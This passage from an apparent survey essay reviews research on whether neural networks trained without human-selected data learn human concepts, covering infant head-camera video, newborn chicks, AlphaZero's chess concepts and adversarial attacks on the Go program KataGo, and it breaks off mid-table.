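At five frames a second, the video from S comes to about 3.5 million frames, which trained the network as well as 128,000 photographs did. One photograph was therefore as useful as about 27 frames. Successive frames are nearly identical, which would explain much of this difference. Photographer bias may explain some of it too, but the YouTube clips suggest its effect on these scores is modest. People aimed the cameras in those clips, which are also far more varied than one child's surroundings, yet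 they added only about five points.

Because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, these scores don't show that the network separates the categories without labels. To test this, Orhan and Lake averaged the network's representations of the pictures in each ImageNet category and checked which categories were close together. Dogs, birds, reptiles, insects, vehicles, musical instruments, food and clothing tended to form separate clusters, which were weak or absent in an untrained network. The pictures nearest to an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals, but those nearest to a thatched roof included rolls of hay, which have a similar texture.

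Few toddlers meet reptiles at home, so the network probably grouped them using general features learned from other things. Some of these may be features of the background, since photographs of reptiles tend to have similar backgrounds. The networks trained on children's video were more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on all of ImageNet, and worse at picking out the object. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so it could come from seeing too few different backgrounds rather than from a lack of photographs with the object centred.

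Finer details also seem to need more data. Orhan and Lake trained another kind of network on S's video to fill in the lower half of a picture. It could continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it drew implausible legs on a dog. A network trained on all of ImageNet did much better.

The gap in colour is more surprising. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on infants' video failed to tell colours apart but represented size more strongly than web-trained models, which did better on colour. A network can evidently train on hundreds of hours of colour video without learning to represent colour as people do, whereas language models recovered much of the human arrangement of colours from text.

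### Objects as things that move together

Orhan and Lake's networks treated each frame as a separate picture. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) also used motion in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from a second frame, recorded less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network mainly needs the patches to work out how the objects and the camera have moved.

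This gives researchers a way to find objects without labels. Suppose a frame shows a cup on a table. The researchers shift a patch on the cup's handle to one side and let the network predict the result. If the network has learned that a cup's parts move together, the rest of the cup will also move in its prediction, while the table will stay still. The researchers count everything that moves with the patch as one object.

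After training on 868 hours of BabyView, the network picked out objects about as well as several networks that had learned from labelled outlines, and slightly worse than SAM2, which learned from large-scale human annotations. The test counted any distinct, bounded thing as an object, whatever people call it. The network also identified the farther of two points with over 90% accuracy, and came close to 100% on most tests of simple physical events, such as what happens to an object when someone moves the one beneath it. A network trained on only 132 hours from a single child performed similarly on most tasks.

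Of all the concepts that networks have learned from children's video, *object*, in the sense of something whose parts move together, has the best claim to reflect a natural division in the world. The parts of a cup move together whether or not anyone has a word for cups. Bosch and colleagues allowed that this kind of concept might be common to all animals. People still had some influence, because the researchers already had "moves together" in mind when they wrote the procedure for finding objects, but they didn't decide which pixels would move.

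The footage contained the structure of the world in every case, but whether a network learned it depended heavily on the learning method. When Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames, the network did substantially worse. V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, scored close to 100% on most of the physical tests after its usual training, but not after training on BabyView.

Aw and colleagues also tested how well the networks predicted brain activity. Training on BabyView instead of the usual data lowered V-JEPA2's best scores in higher visual areas by 10.4% on average, but their own network's by only about 2%. A network can therefore resemble the brain closely without training on pictures that people selected. Aw and colleagues do not settle how a child acquires named categories such as *dog* or *chair*.

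### Linking words to things

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the network also received words. The researchers paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of S's video, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period, and trained a contrastive learner on the pairs.

In the main test, the network received a word and four frames from S's video and had to choose the frame the word described. It was correct 61.6% of the time over 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the network scored 26.7%, so neither the words alone nor the frames alone were enough.

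The network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background, scoring 34.7% over 64 categories. CLIP, which was trained on many such pictures, scored 99.4%. A simple classifier that used the same kind of visual network and was trained on labelled examples of these photographs reached 90.7%, so much of the network's difficulty lay in connecting words to objects.

Some words show what speech adds. "Stairs" matched two separate clusters of frames, one of wooden stairs indoors and one of blue stairs outdoors. The network's visual representation kept the clusters apart, and the family connected them by using one word for both. The network also learned to associate "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned the child's hands while the child was playing in sand. That association came from the speakers' habits, much as the one between herons and fog came from the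 photographer's taste.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with all three children and 41 categories. The best scores were 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. After watching some of A's videos, they suggested that A's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. They took visual networks trained on BabyView and web-trained versions of DINOv3, and taught both to match words with frames. The best DINOv3 version scored 81.6% on test photographs from 60 categories of common objects. The networks trained on BabyView did far worse at every amount of data, although they could sort the same photographs almost perfectly when the researchers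 supplied an average representation for each category. The web-trained networks also did better when the test used BabyView frames instead of photographs, so familiarity with tidy photographs does not explain their advantage.

This advantage may come from human photographers, but it may also come from the amount of data, because the web-trained networks had seen about 175 times as many images. Frank and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Video from one child or a few children worked about as well as the same amount from many, so a wider range of homes did not help much.

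Speech about visible things made a large difference. Only about 10% of the utterances referred to something in the frame, according to ratings by Google's Gemini. With the best visual network, training on those utterances alone raised the score to 88.8%, and removing them from the full set lowered it sharply. Frank and colleagues also compared how the model related nouns to one another with adults' judgements of the same relations. The correlation was at most 0.31, compared with 0.45 for a simple word-embedding model trained on the same speech without video. Most of what made these relations humanlike was already in the parents' speech, though the video added something.

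### What people still contribute

Infants partly choose their own training data by where they turn and what they pick up and bring closer. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes an earlier collection of 143 hours of video in which infants' views shifted from faces to hands as they grew older. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) compared video crops centered on where toddlers looked with crops at random points, and found that toddlers' looking helps networks learn objects. Orhan and Lake accept that their results concern visual input that the child has already structured to some extent.

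This may matter less for broad visual skills than for learning about objects. In Orhan and Lake's tests, models trained on video from adults' head cameras did about as well as models trained on video from children's, though adults look at different things and use their hands differently. But human attention directed the cameras in both cases, so the comparison does not show what a model would learn from a camera that no one aimed.

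Families recorded most of BabyView at home, where nearly everything in view is human-made. Yang (2025) found that a small set of objects dominates what infants see in these recordings, and that children tend to learn the words for frequently seen objects earlier.

Researchers then choose the tests, which mostly cover nouns that parents use and things that are easy to photograph. Their tools can also bring in human data. For example, Frank and colleagues selected the useful utterances with Gemini, a model trained on a vast amount of human text and images. The score of 88.8% therefore reflects more human knowledge than the children's recordings contain.

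### One object in a bare chamber

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University removes most of these influences by using chicks. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that young rats, pigeons and monkeys need a parent, so they see at least one other animal from the start. A chick can live alone from the day it hatches. It also imprints, meaning it becomes attached to an object it sees early in life and tries to stay near it.

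The laboratory hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on one screen. In the second week, the chick saw this object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The researchers counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from the original range of views and from 11 new ones.

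For *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. They moved a virtual observer around it, recorded what it saw and trained networks on the pictures. These pictures match a chick's visual experience far more closely than is possible with a child's, although the observer didn't follow any particular chick's path and couldn't see its own body. If a network and a child differ, the cause could be the 99% of the child's life that the camera missed. A chick's visual experience is known almost completely, and it includes no words, photographs or furniture.

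Five self-supervised methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% at distinguishing the two objects in views the classifier had not seen, where chance was 50%. The classifiers learned from labelled pictures of both objects, help that the chicks never had, so Pandey and colleagues ran a second test without labels. They trained a network to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object, then compared its errors on the two objects. The errors were smaller for the familiar object in four of the five networks.

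Networks that learned from the order of the frames also did well and badly on roughly the same views as the chicks. Nearly all of them matched the chicks' average pattern as closely as a typical chick did. This is good evidence that the networks and chicks behave similarly, but weaker evidence that they represent objects similarly, because some views of an object are less like the original view than others and might be harder for any learner.

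In the most informative comparison, Pandey and colleagues trained the same networks on video from adults' head cameras, with the same number of pictures, and gave them the chicks' test. Seven of the 11 networks did better after training on this video, two after training on the chamber, and two showed no clear difference. Overall, the scores were similar. A bare chamber with one object and a human environment full of artefacts have little in common apart from solid surfaces and a moving viewpoint, so the networks probably learned from these to recognise an object from a new angle. This supports the realist for one basic ability. It is not evidence about kinds such as *dog*, since the chicks and the networks only had to tell two objects apart.

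### Inherited or learned

A chick that recognises an object in its second week may have learned how objects look from different angles, or it may have hatched with a visual system that already handles changes in angle. Researchers can use neural networks to distinguish the two possibilities because they can test a network before training it.

| Network | Untrained | Trained | Gain from learning |
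|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 points |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 points |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 points |

These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. This design accounted for most of the 34-layer network's performance above chance, while learning accounted for nearly all of the four-layer network's. After training, their scores differ by only three points, so we can't infer from a good score how much of a chick's ability is innate. Researchers can't give the same test to an untrained chick either, because a chick that has never seen an object has nothing to recognise.

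Researchers can change what a chick sees. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey and colleagues cite other experiments in which chicks that saw an object move too quickly or jerkily formed distorted representations of it or failed to recognise it from new views. Object recognition therefore depends partly on experience. Evolution may have supplied a system that learns well only from things that move as solid objects normally do.

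Shared inheritance also complicates comparisons between chicks and people. Pandey and colleagues describe evidence that birds and mammals have homologous sensory circuits, inherited from a common ancestor. If chicks and children both treat a turning object as a single thing, these inherited circuits may be part of the reason. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the world itself leads learners to the same concepts, just as agreement between networks is weaker evidence when they share training data. As in Quine's account of human similarity, natural selection would have favoured circuits that judge solid objects correctly, but also whatever else suited the ancestor's needs.

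Convolutional networks did not evolve, but engineers based them on the visual cortex of animals, so their design includes some of what animals inherit. Transformers are a better test because they have no built-in assumption about how the parts of a picture fit together. Pandey and colleagues trained transformers to give similar representations to frames that were close together in time. The transformers matched or exceeded the chicks' performance, which suggests that a learner with very little in common with a bird can acquire this ability from experience of a single solid object.

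## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, which never saw a human game

Networks trained on infant video or in the chick's chamber learned about solid objects, which almost any animal has to deal with. Chess players use much more abstract concepts, such as *king safety* and *fork* (one piece attacking two others at once), which people developed over centuries of play. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself. If its network represents these concepts, it can't have acquired them from human games or commentary.

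McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose AlphaZero because it learned without human games and plays better than any person when it combines its network with search. They suggested that earlier networks might have learned understandable concepts only "because they are exposed solely to human-generated data". Those networks also performed no better than people, so their representations might have been understandable just because they were simple.

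### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game. A search procedure uses both to try promising moves and likely replies, then revises its estimate of which move is best.

Training starts with random settings, so the first games are random too. It then repeats a cycle:

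1. AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move.
2. Training brings the network's policy closer to the moves that the search favoured, and its value closer to the final results.
3. The updated network takes over in the next games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so each cycle gives the network slightly better play to learn from. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps of 4,096 positions each and saved copies of the network along the way. This let them see both when a concept appeared during training and where in the network.

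### How the probes worked

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions. These are versions of 13 basic scores, including material (the total worth of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and an overall total. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts, such as whether a knight is making a fork, whether a player still has both bishops, and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

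They then took positions from 100,000 human games and gave them to the network, which has 20 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers. For every concept, layer and saved copy, they trained a separate probe on up to 100,000 positions. If z is the layer's activity and c is the correct value of the concept, the probe predicts w·z + b. For concepts with a numerical score, fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

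average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|).

This resembles the formula behind the encoding score, but its penalty makes the probe sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero and it can use only a small part of the network's activity.

Sparsity prevents the probe from computing a concept that the network hasn't computed itself. For example, the difference between the two players' piece counts is a simple sum over the board, and a probe with a weight for every piece on every square could calculate it directly from the input. A sparse probe has too few weights to do this. McGrath and colleagues found that their sparse probe could read this difference only after the network was trained, and more accurately in later layers, so the network had evidently gathered the information into a few numbers.

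In one control, the probes received the raw position instead of the network's activity, which showed how much the network's processing added. In the other, the probes had to predict random numbers. Success at this would have shown that they could fit anything, so their success with real concepts would have meant little.

The researchers measured accuracy on 30,000 positions that they had not used for fitting. For numerical concepts, the measure was

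r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

### Human concepts during training

Probes could accurately read many of the concepts from the trained network, including some complicated ones. After ten layers, a probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. A probe could also detect whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, and its accuracy rose throughout the layers. The network therefore represents some consequences of the opponent's possible moves before any search takes place.

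McGrath and colleagues also compared human concepts with AlphaZero's own assessment of a position, the value v. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + b),

where d₁ to d₅ are the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The function tanh keeps the result between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. The weights show how much each kind of piece contributes to the assessment. They approached the conventional values that beginners learn, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

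| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes important in the network's assessment of positions |
| 25,000–60,000 | The policy adopts standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts start to improve; king safety, threats and mobility start to help predict the assessment |
| 64,000 | The probe for Stockfish's total score passes 75% |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the conventional ones |

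A second training run, with its own random starting point and its own games, gave very similar probe results. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's co-authors, also compared games between successive versions of the network before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps understood material, which human beginners also learn about first, much better than the one at 16,000, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

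The piece values are especially informative because they come from AlphaZero's evaluations of positions, which it learned from the results of its own games. It was not given the conventional values, such as a rook being worth about five pawns. The researchers' expectations may have slightly influenced the results, since they rejected a common fitting method because it gave weights they considered too low. But this choice is unlikely to have produced the whole conventional scale.

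McGrath and colleagues also examined the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score most overrated White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to take the capture into account. A network's version of a human concept can therefore agree with the original in most positions but differ for a good reason in the rest.

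### Concepts that were missing or faded

The probes failed for some concepts, with a few scoring near zero in every layer throughout training. A disproportionate number of the poorly read concepts concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop. AlphaZero may not represent these concepts, or the probes may have missed them. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over more of the network than a sparse probe can use.

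In well-trained networks, the probes for threats, material and imbalance did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. Imbalance is Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces, which, for example, rewards having two bishops rather than a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues think the network may use these concepts in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or may encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's assessment.

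*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in another network, which was trained on Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play. Probes for six strategic concepts were typically 70–85% accurate in early layers and 50–65% by layer 15. The paper calls the later representations alien. A less dramatic explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, so they no longer need a description of the position that a probe can easily decode.

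McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns, to look beyond the concepts they had chosen. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. So we know that AlphaZero represents many human concepts, but not what share of its concepts are human.

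### Openings and human moves

McGrath and colleagues found that White's first move became less varied as AlphaZero trained, whereas it became more varied over the history of recorded human games. If the game itself leads every learner to the same ideas, AlphaZero's openings might be expected to develop as human openings did. The researchers measured variety by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of move i. Entropy is zero if everyone plays the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 possible moves are equally likely. In human games, it rose from 0.33 bits in 1400–1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's entropy started at 4.32 bits and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs.

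This difference is weak evidence about concepts, because a random network starts with roughly equal preferences, while people copy openings from each other, and only 135 recorded games represent the first four centuries. The Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, is more informative. Black's two main replies are a pawn move and the Berlin Defence, and chess theorists consider them about equally good. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave the Berlin a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move 86–89%. The runs found similar piece values but settled on different replies where the game doesn't clearly favour either one. A network can therefore develop something like a convention without human influence.

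Networks trained on human games choose different moves from networks trained by self-play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network based on AlphaZero but trained on human games. Depending on the version and the players, Maia predicted between 46% and 52% of human moves. No version of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, predicted more than 46%.

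How often an engine's moves match human moves also depends on the players' skill. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, found that the strongest version of Leela they tested matched 40% of moves by the least skilled of three groups and 48% of moves by masters. Stockfish at its highest setting matched 37% and 45%. A simple explanation is that stronger players more often find good moves, which Leela and Stockfish also tend to play. Maia-2, which learned from human games, matched 52% of the least skilled group's moves and 54% of the masters' moves.

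Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so these figures measure shared concepts only indirectly. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the same basic network design on Leela's self-play games and on human games, and report that it learns features for forks and pins. A more direct test would probe both versions for the same concepts to estimate how much the human games add. Concepts equally clear in both would probably come from the game, while those found only in the version trained on human games would probably come from how people play.

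### Looking for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have, and tested whether people could learn them.

Researchers first gave AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, and counted how many independent dimensions the network's activity covered. In layer 19, the activity covered 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The positions themselves covered slightly fewer dimensions in AlphaZero's games (728) than in human games (730), so greater variety on the board does not explain the result.

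Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games involve concepts missing from human games. The evidence is weak, because both figures describe activity in AlphaZero's network, not in human minds. The network trained on its own games, so it may simply distinguish more finely between the kinds of positions that arise in them. This kind of count also includes dimensions along which the activity hardly varies, and a dimension need not correspond to a concept.

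To find specific concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for the sparsest list of numbers v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Such a v picks out something more strongly present throughout the preferred plan, without anyone having to name the concept in advance. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

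The next stage tested whether each concept could be taught, and it eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples of that concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. A further test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates because they were not consistently easier to describe using activity from AlphaZero's games than using activity from human games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

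Four leading grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The paper doesn't identify individual players' scores.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per test | Before study | After study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
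| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% | 42 points |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% | 25 points |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% | 17 points |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% | 6 points |

The four players together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before study and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to expect unusual moves without grasping the particular concepts.

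The concepts partly resembled human ones. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which is a familiar idea. The advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero often combined known concepts in ways that go against normal human principles. For instance, it gave less weight to material and more to space and active pieces.

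They suggest that these differences come from the circumstances in which people and AlphaZero play. People get tired, run short of time and face opponents who make mistakes, so they may simplify a winning position or complicate a drawn one. AlphaZero learned against itself and had no incentive to win quickly. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, because two learners can share many concepts and still weigh them differently, even in a game with fixed rules.

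### Readable concepts and used concepts

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer represents every position with three numbers. The first, m, is the difference in material, the second, s, is a score for king safety, and the third, q, is 1 if White has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the network calculates its assessment as

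v = 0.6m + 0.4s.

A probe can perfectly read a value q that the network has merely carried forward from the input, even if changing q from 1 to 0 has no effect on the network's assessment. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may also be reading something that usually accompanies the concept. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the relevant activity and see whether the output changes.

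Schut and colleagues did this with an existing collection of puzzles grouped by strategic theme. They found the direction v that represented each theme in a layer and moved the activity z slightly towards it:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v.

α and β control the size of the change. After the change, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, and it improved most on the themes whose directions had been most accurate on new positions. At least some human strategic concepts can therefore influence AlphaZero's moves. A large change can put the network into a state that no real position would produce, so the size must be chosen carefully.

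Newer work on Leela allows closer comparisons. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's processing down into simpler features without choosing concepts beforehand. They examined what activated the features, then wrote and tested rules describing some of them. They also showed that suppressing a feature could change the probability of a move.

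The rules fitted some features much better than others. One feature marked squares that a player's own knight could reach. Its rule held whenever the feature was active, and the feature was active in 61% of the cases the rule covered. Another seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. Its rule held 67% of the time the feature was active, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covered. Lin and colleagues attribute such low coverage to the network splitting one human concept into several narrower features. If so, the human label is roughly right but less specific than the network's features.

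A network can also find the correct move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity in each of Leela's layers into move probabilities to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers ranked another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 87% of which involved a sacrifice.

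Jenner and colleagues had already found that Leela's network represents future moves when it solves a puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues found the same in forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the player's following move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting a single connection that carried this information often made the correct first move less likely. The network therefore used this information, but it did not determine the final choice.

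Leela's final layers seemed to favour safe moves. To test this, the researchers used Stockfish 8's definitions of king safety and threats, following McGrath and colleagues. When they shifted Leela's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that something close to the human concept of a threat affects Leela's play. Leela may still represent safety differently, since the researchers used Stockfish's definitions only as approximations.

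### What people still contributed

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test because it never trained on human data. Its training games did not come from humans, but people contributed to the experiment in other ways.

- The rules. People invented the board, the pieces, their moves and the aim of the game.
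- The input. AlphaZero received a separate map of the board for each kind of piece, so it did not have to discover that bishops and knights are different.
- The concepts probed for. Stockfish's developers and the researchers chose all 209 of them. Eight recorded whether a capture on a particular square came next in the human game, so they described human behaviour as well as the position.
- The probe inputs. Every position used to fit and test the probes came from a human game.

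The last of these could affect the results, because some features of a position tend to occur together in human games. In a separate analysis of grandmaster games, McGrath and colleagues examined a unit in the first layer that responded to a row of pawns near the centre. The unit couldn't detect rooks in distant corners, but its activity correlated with them because both arrangements are common in the opening. A probe could rely on a similar correlation and appear to detect a concept that the network doesn't represent.

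McGrath and colleagues used one fixed set of positions so that any change in a probe's accuracy during training had to come from the network. Researchers could now repeat the test on positions from AlphaZero's own games and on random legal positions. If a probe fitted to human games still worked on both, accidental correlations in human play would be unlikely to explain its accuracy.

### The structure of one small game

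Human data can't explain why AlphaZero's piece values resemble ours, or why its network represents checkmate threats. It is less clear whether such agreement is evidence of natural joints, because people invented chess, and a fork isn't a natural kind in the way that zinc is. But once the rules are fixed, whether forks work doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a fork is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. It often wins a piece because the opponent can make only one move at a time and may be unable to save both targets.

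Chess players also have little room to develop different concepts. The game has 64 squares, six kinds of piece and no hidden information, and every player has the same aim. Anyone who plays well has to keep track of which pieces are under attack and whether the king can escape. The world outside the game isn't already divided into pieces, and different creatures want different things from it. The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones therefore shows that separate learners can develop similar concepts when they share an environment and an aim, but not that they would do so in the wider world.

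Some chess concepts follow from how the pieces move, while others depend on what the players are trying to achieve. In the variant losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, must capture whenever possible, and has a king with no special status. A network trained on this game would probably still represent which pieces attack which squares, because the pieces move in much the same way. But an extra queen would often be a burden, and king safety wouldn't matter.

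Lomasov and colleagues tested a smaller change with Chess960, which keeps the usual aim but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. When they trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. They conclude that the network had memorised familiar arrangements instead of learning the concepts. But the accuracy could also have fallen because the probes, rather than the network, relied on those arrangements, and the researchers had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

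The human concepts in these studies had also been tested unusually strictly. Players who misjudge the worth of a rook tend to lose games, so chess players have had centuries to discard bad ideas. Stockfish's developers also had reason to keep the scores that helped their program win. Human chess concepts are therefore more likely than most to reflect the structure of their subject, and a network that learns the same game has a good chance of finding them. Few everyday concepts are tested so clearly or so often, so AlphaZero's agreement with chess players is weak evidence about whether a network without human data would share our concept of justice, or even of a chair.

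## Go and Othello networks whose concepts differ from ours

McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions from human games, where its concepts could match ours even if they differ in other positions. Researchers later found such a difference in KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and is stronger than any human player. Othello-GPT, a network trained on random Othello games, tracks the discs in a way that its makers did not expect.

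### What it means for a group to be alive

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling all of them.

A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture whatever the opponent does, usually by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes but can place only one stone at a time, and a stone in either eye would have no liberties, so it could not stay on the board. If the group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by filling the outside liberties first and the eye last.

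Whether a group is alive follows from the rules, like whether a fork works in chess. For some positions, a program can prove the answer by checking every relevant reply, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems solved this way. Shape isn't part of the definition of "alive", so a group that forms a ring is alive or dead for the same reasons as any other.

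### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. When the researchers blocked that strategy and trained again, the new version got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it.

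With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

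People can use the same method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports a similar weakness in three other leading programs, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art.

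### Counting around a ring

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position that contained a ring with its activity on one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently. Another version of KataGo, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in the same parts. These parts are therefore probably connected with the failure, but this comparison doesn't show what they calculate.

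KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo was then a convolutional network, so each layer could pass information only between nearby points. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and include the same liberties again.

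Suppose a ring with six liberties is in a race with an enemy group that has eight, and each player is trying to fill the other's liberties first. The ring should normally lose. If the network counts around the ring twice, it gets twelve liberties and predicts that the ring will win. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which takes a more complicated calculation.

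Wu tested many positions in which breaking the ring corrected KataGo's judgement, even when the smaller group inside stayed surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Double counting was a hypothesis, and Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation.

### Why further training did not remove the failure

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The second defence alternated, for nine rounds, between training an attacker to find a weakness and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of the work,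 adds a result with more search. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded.

| Network | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
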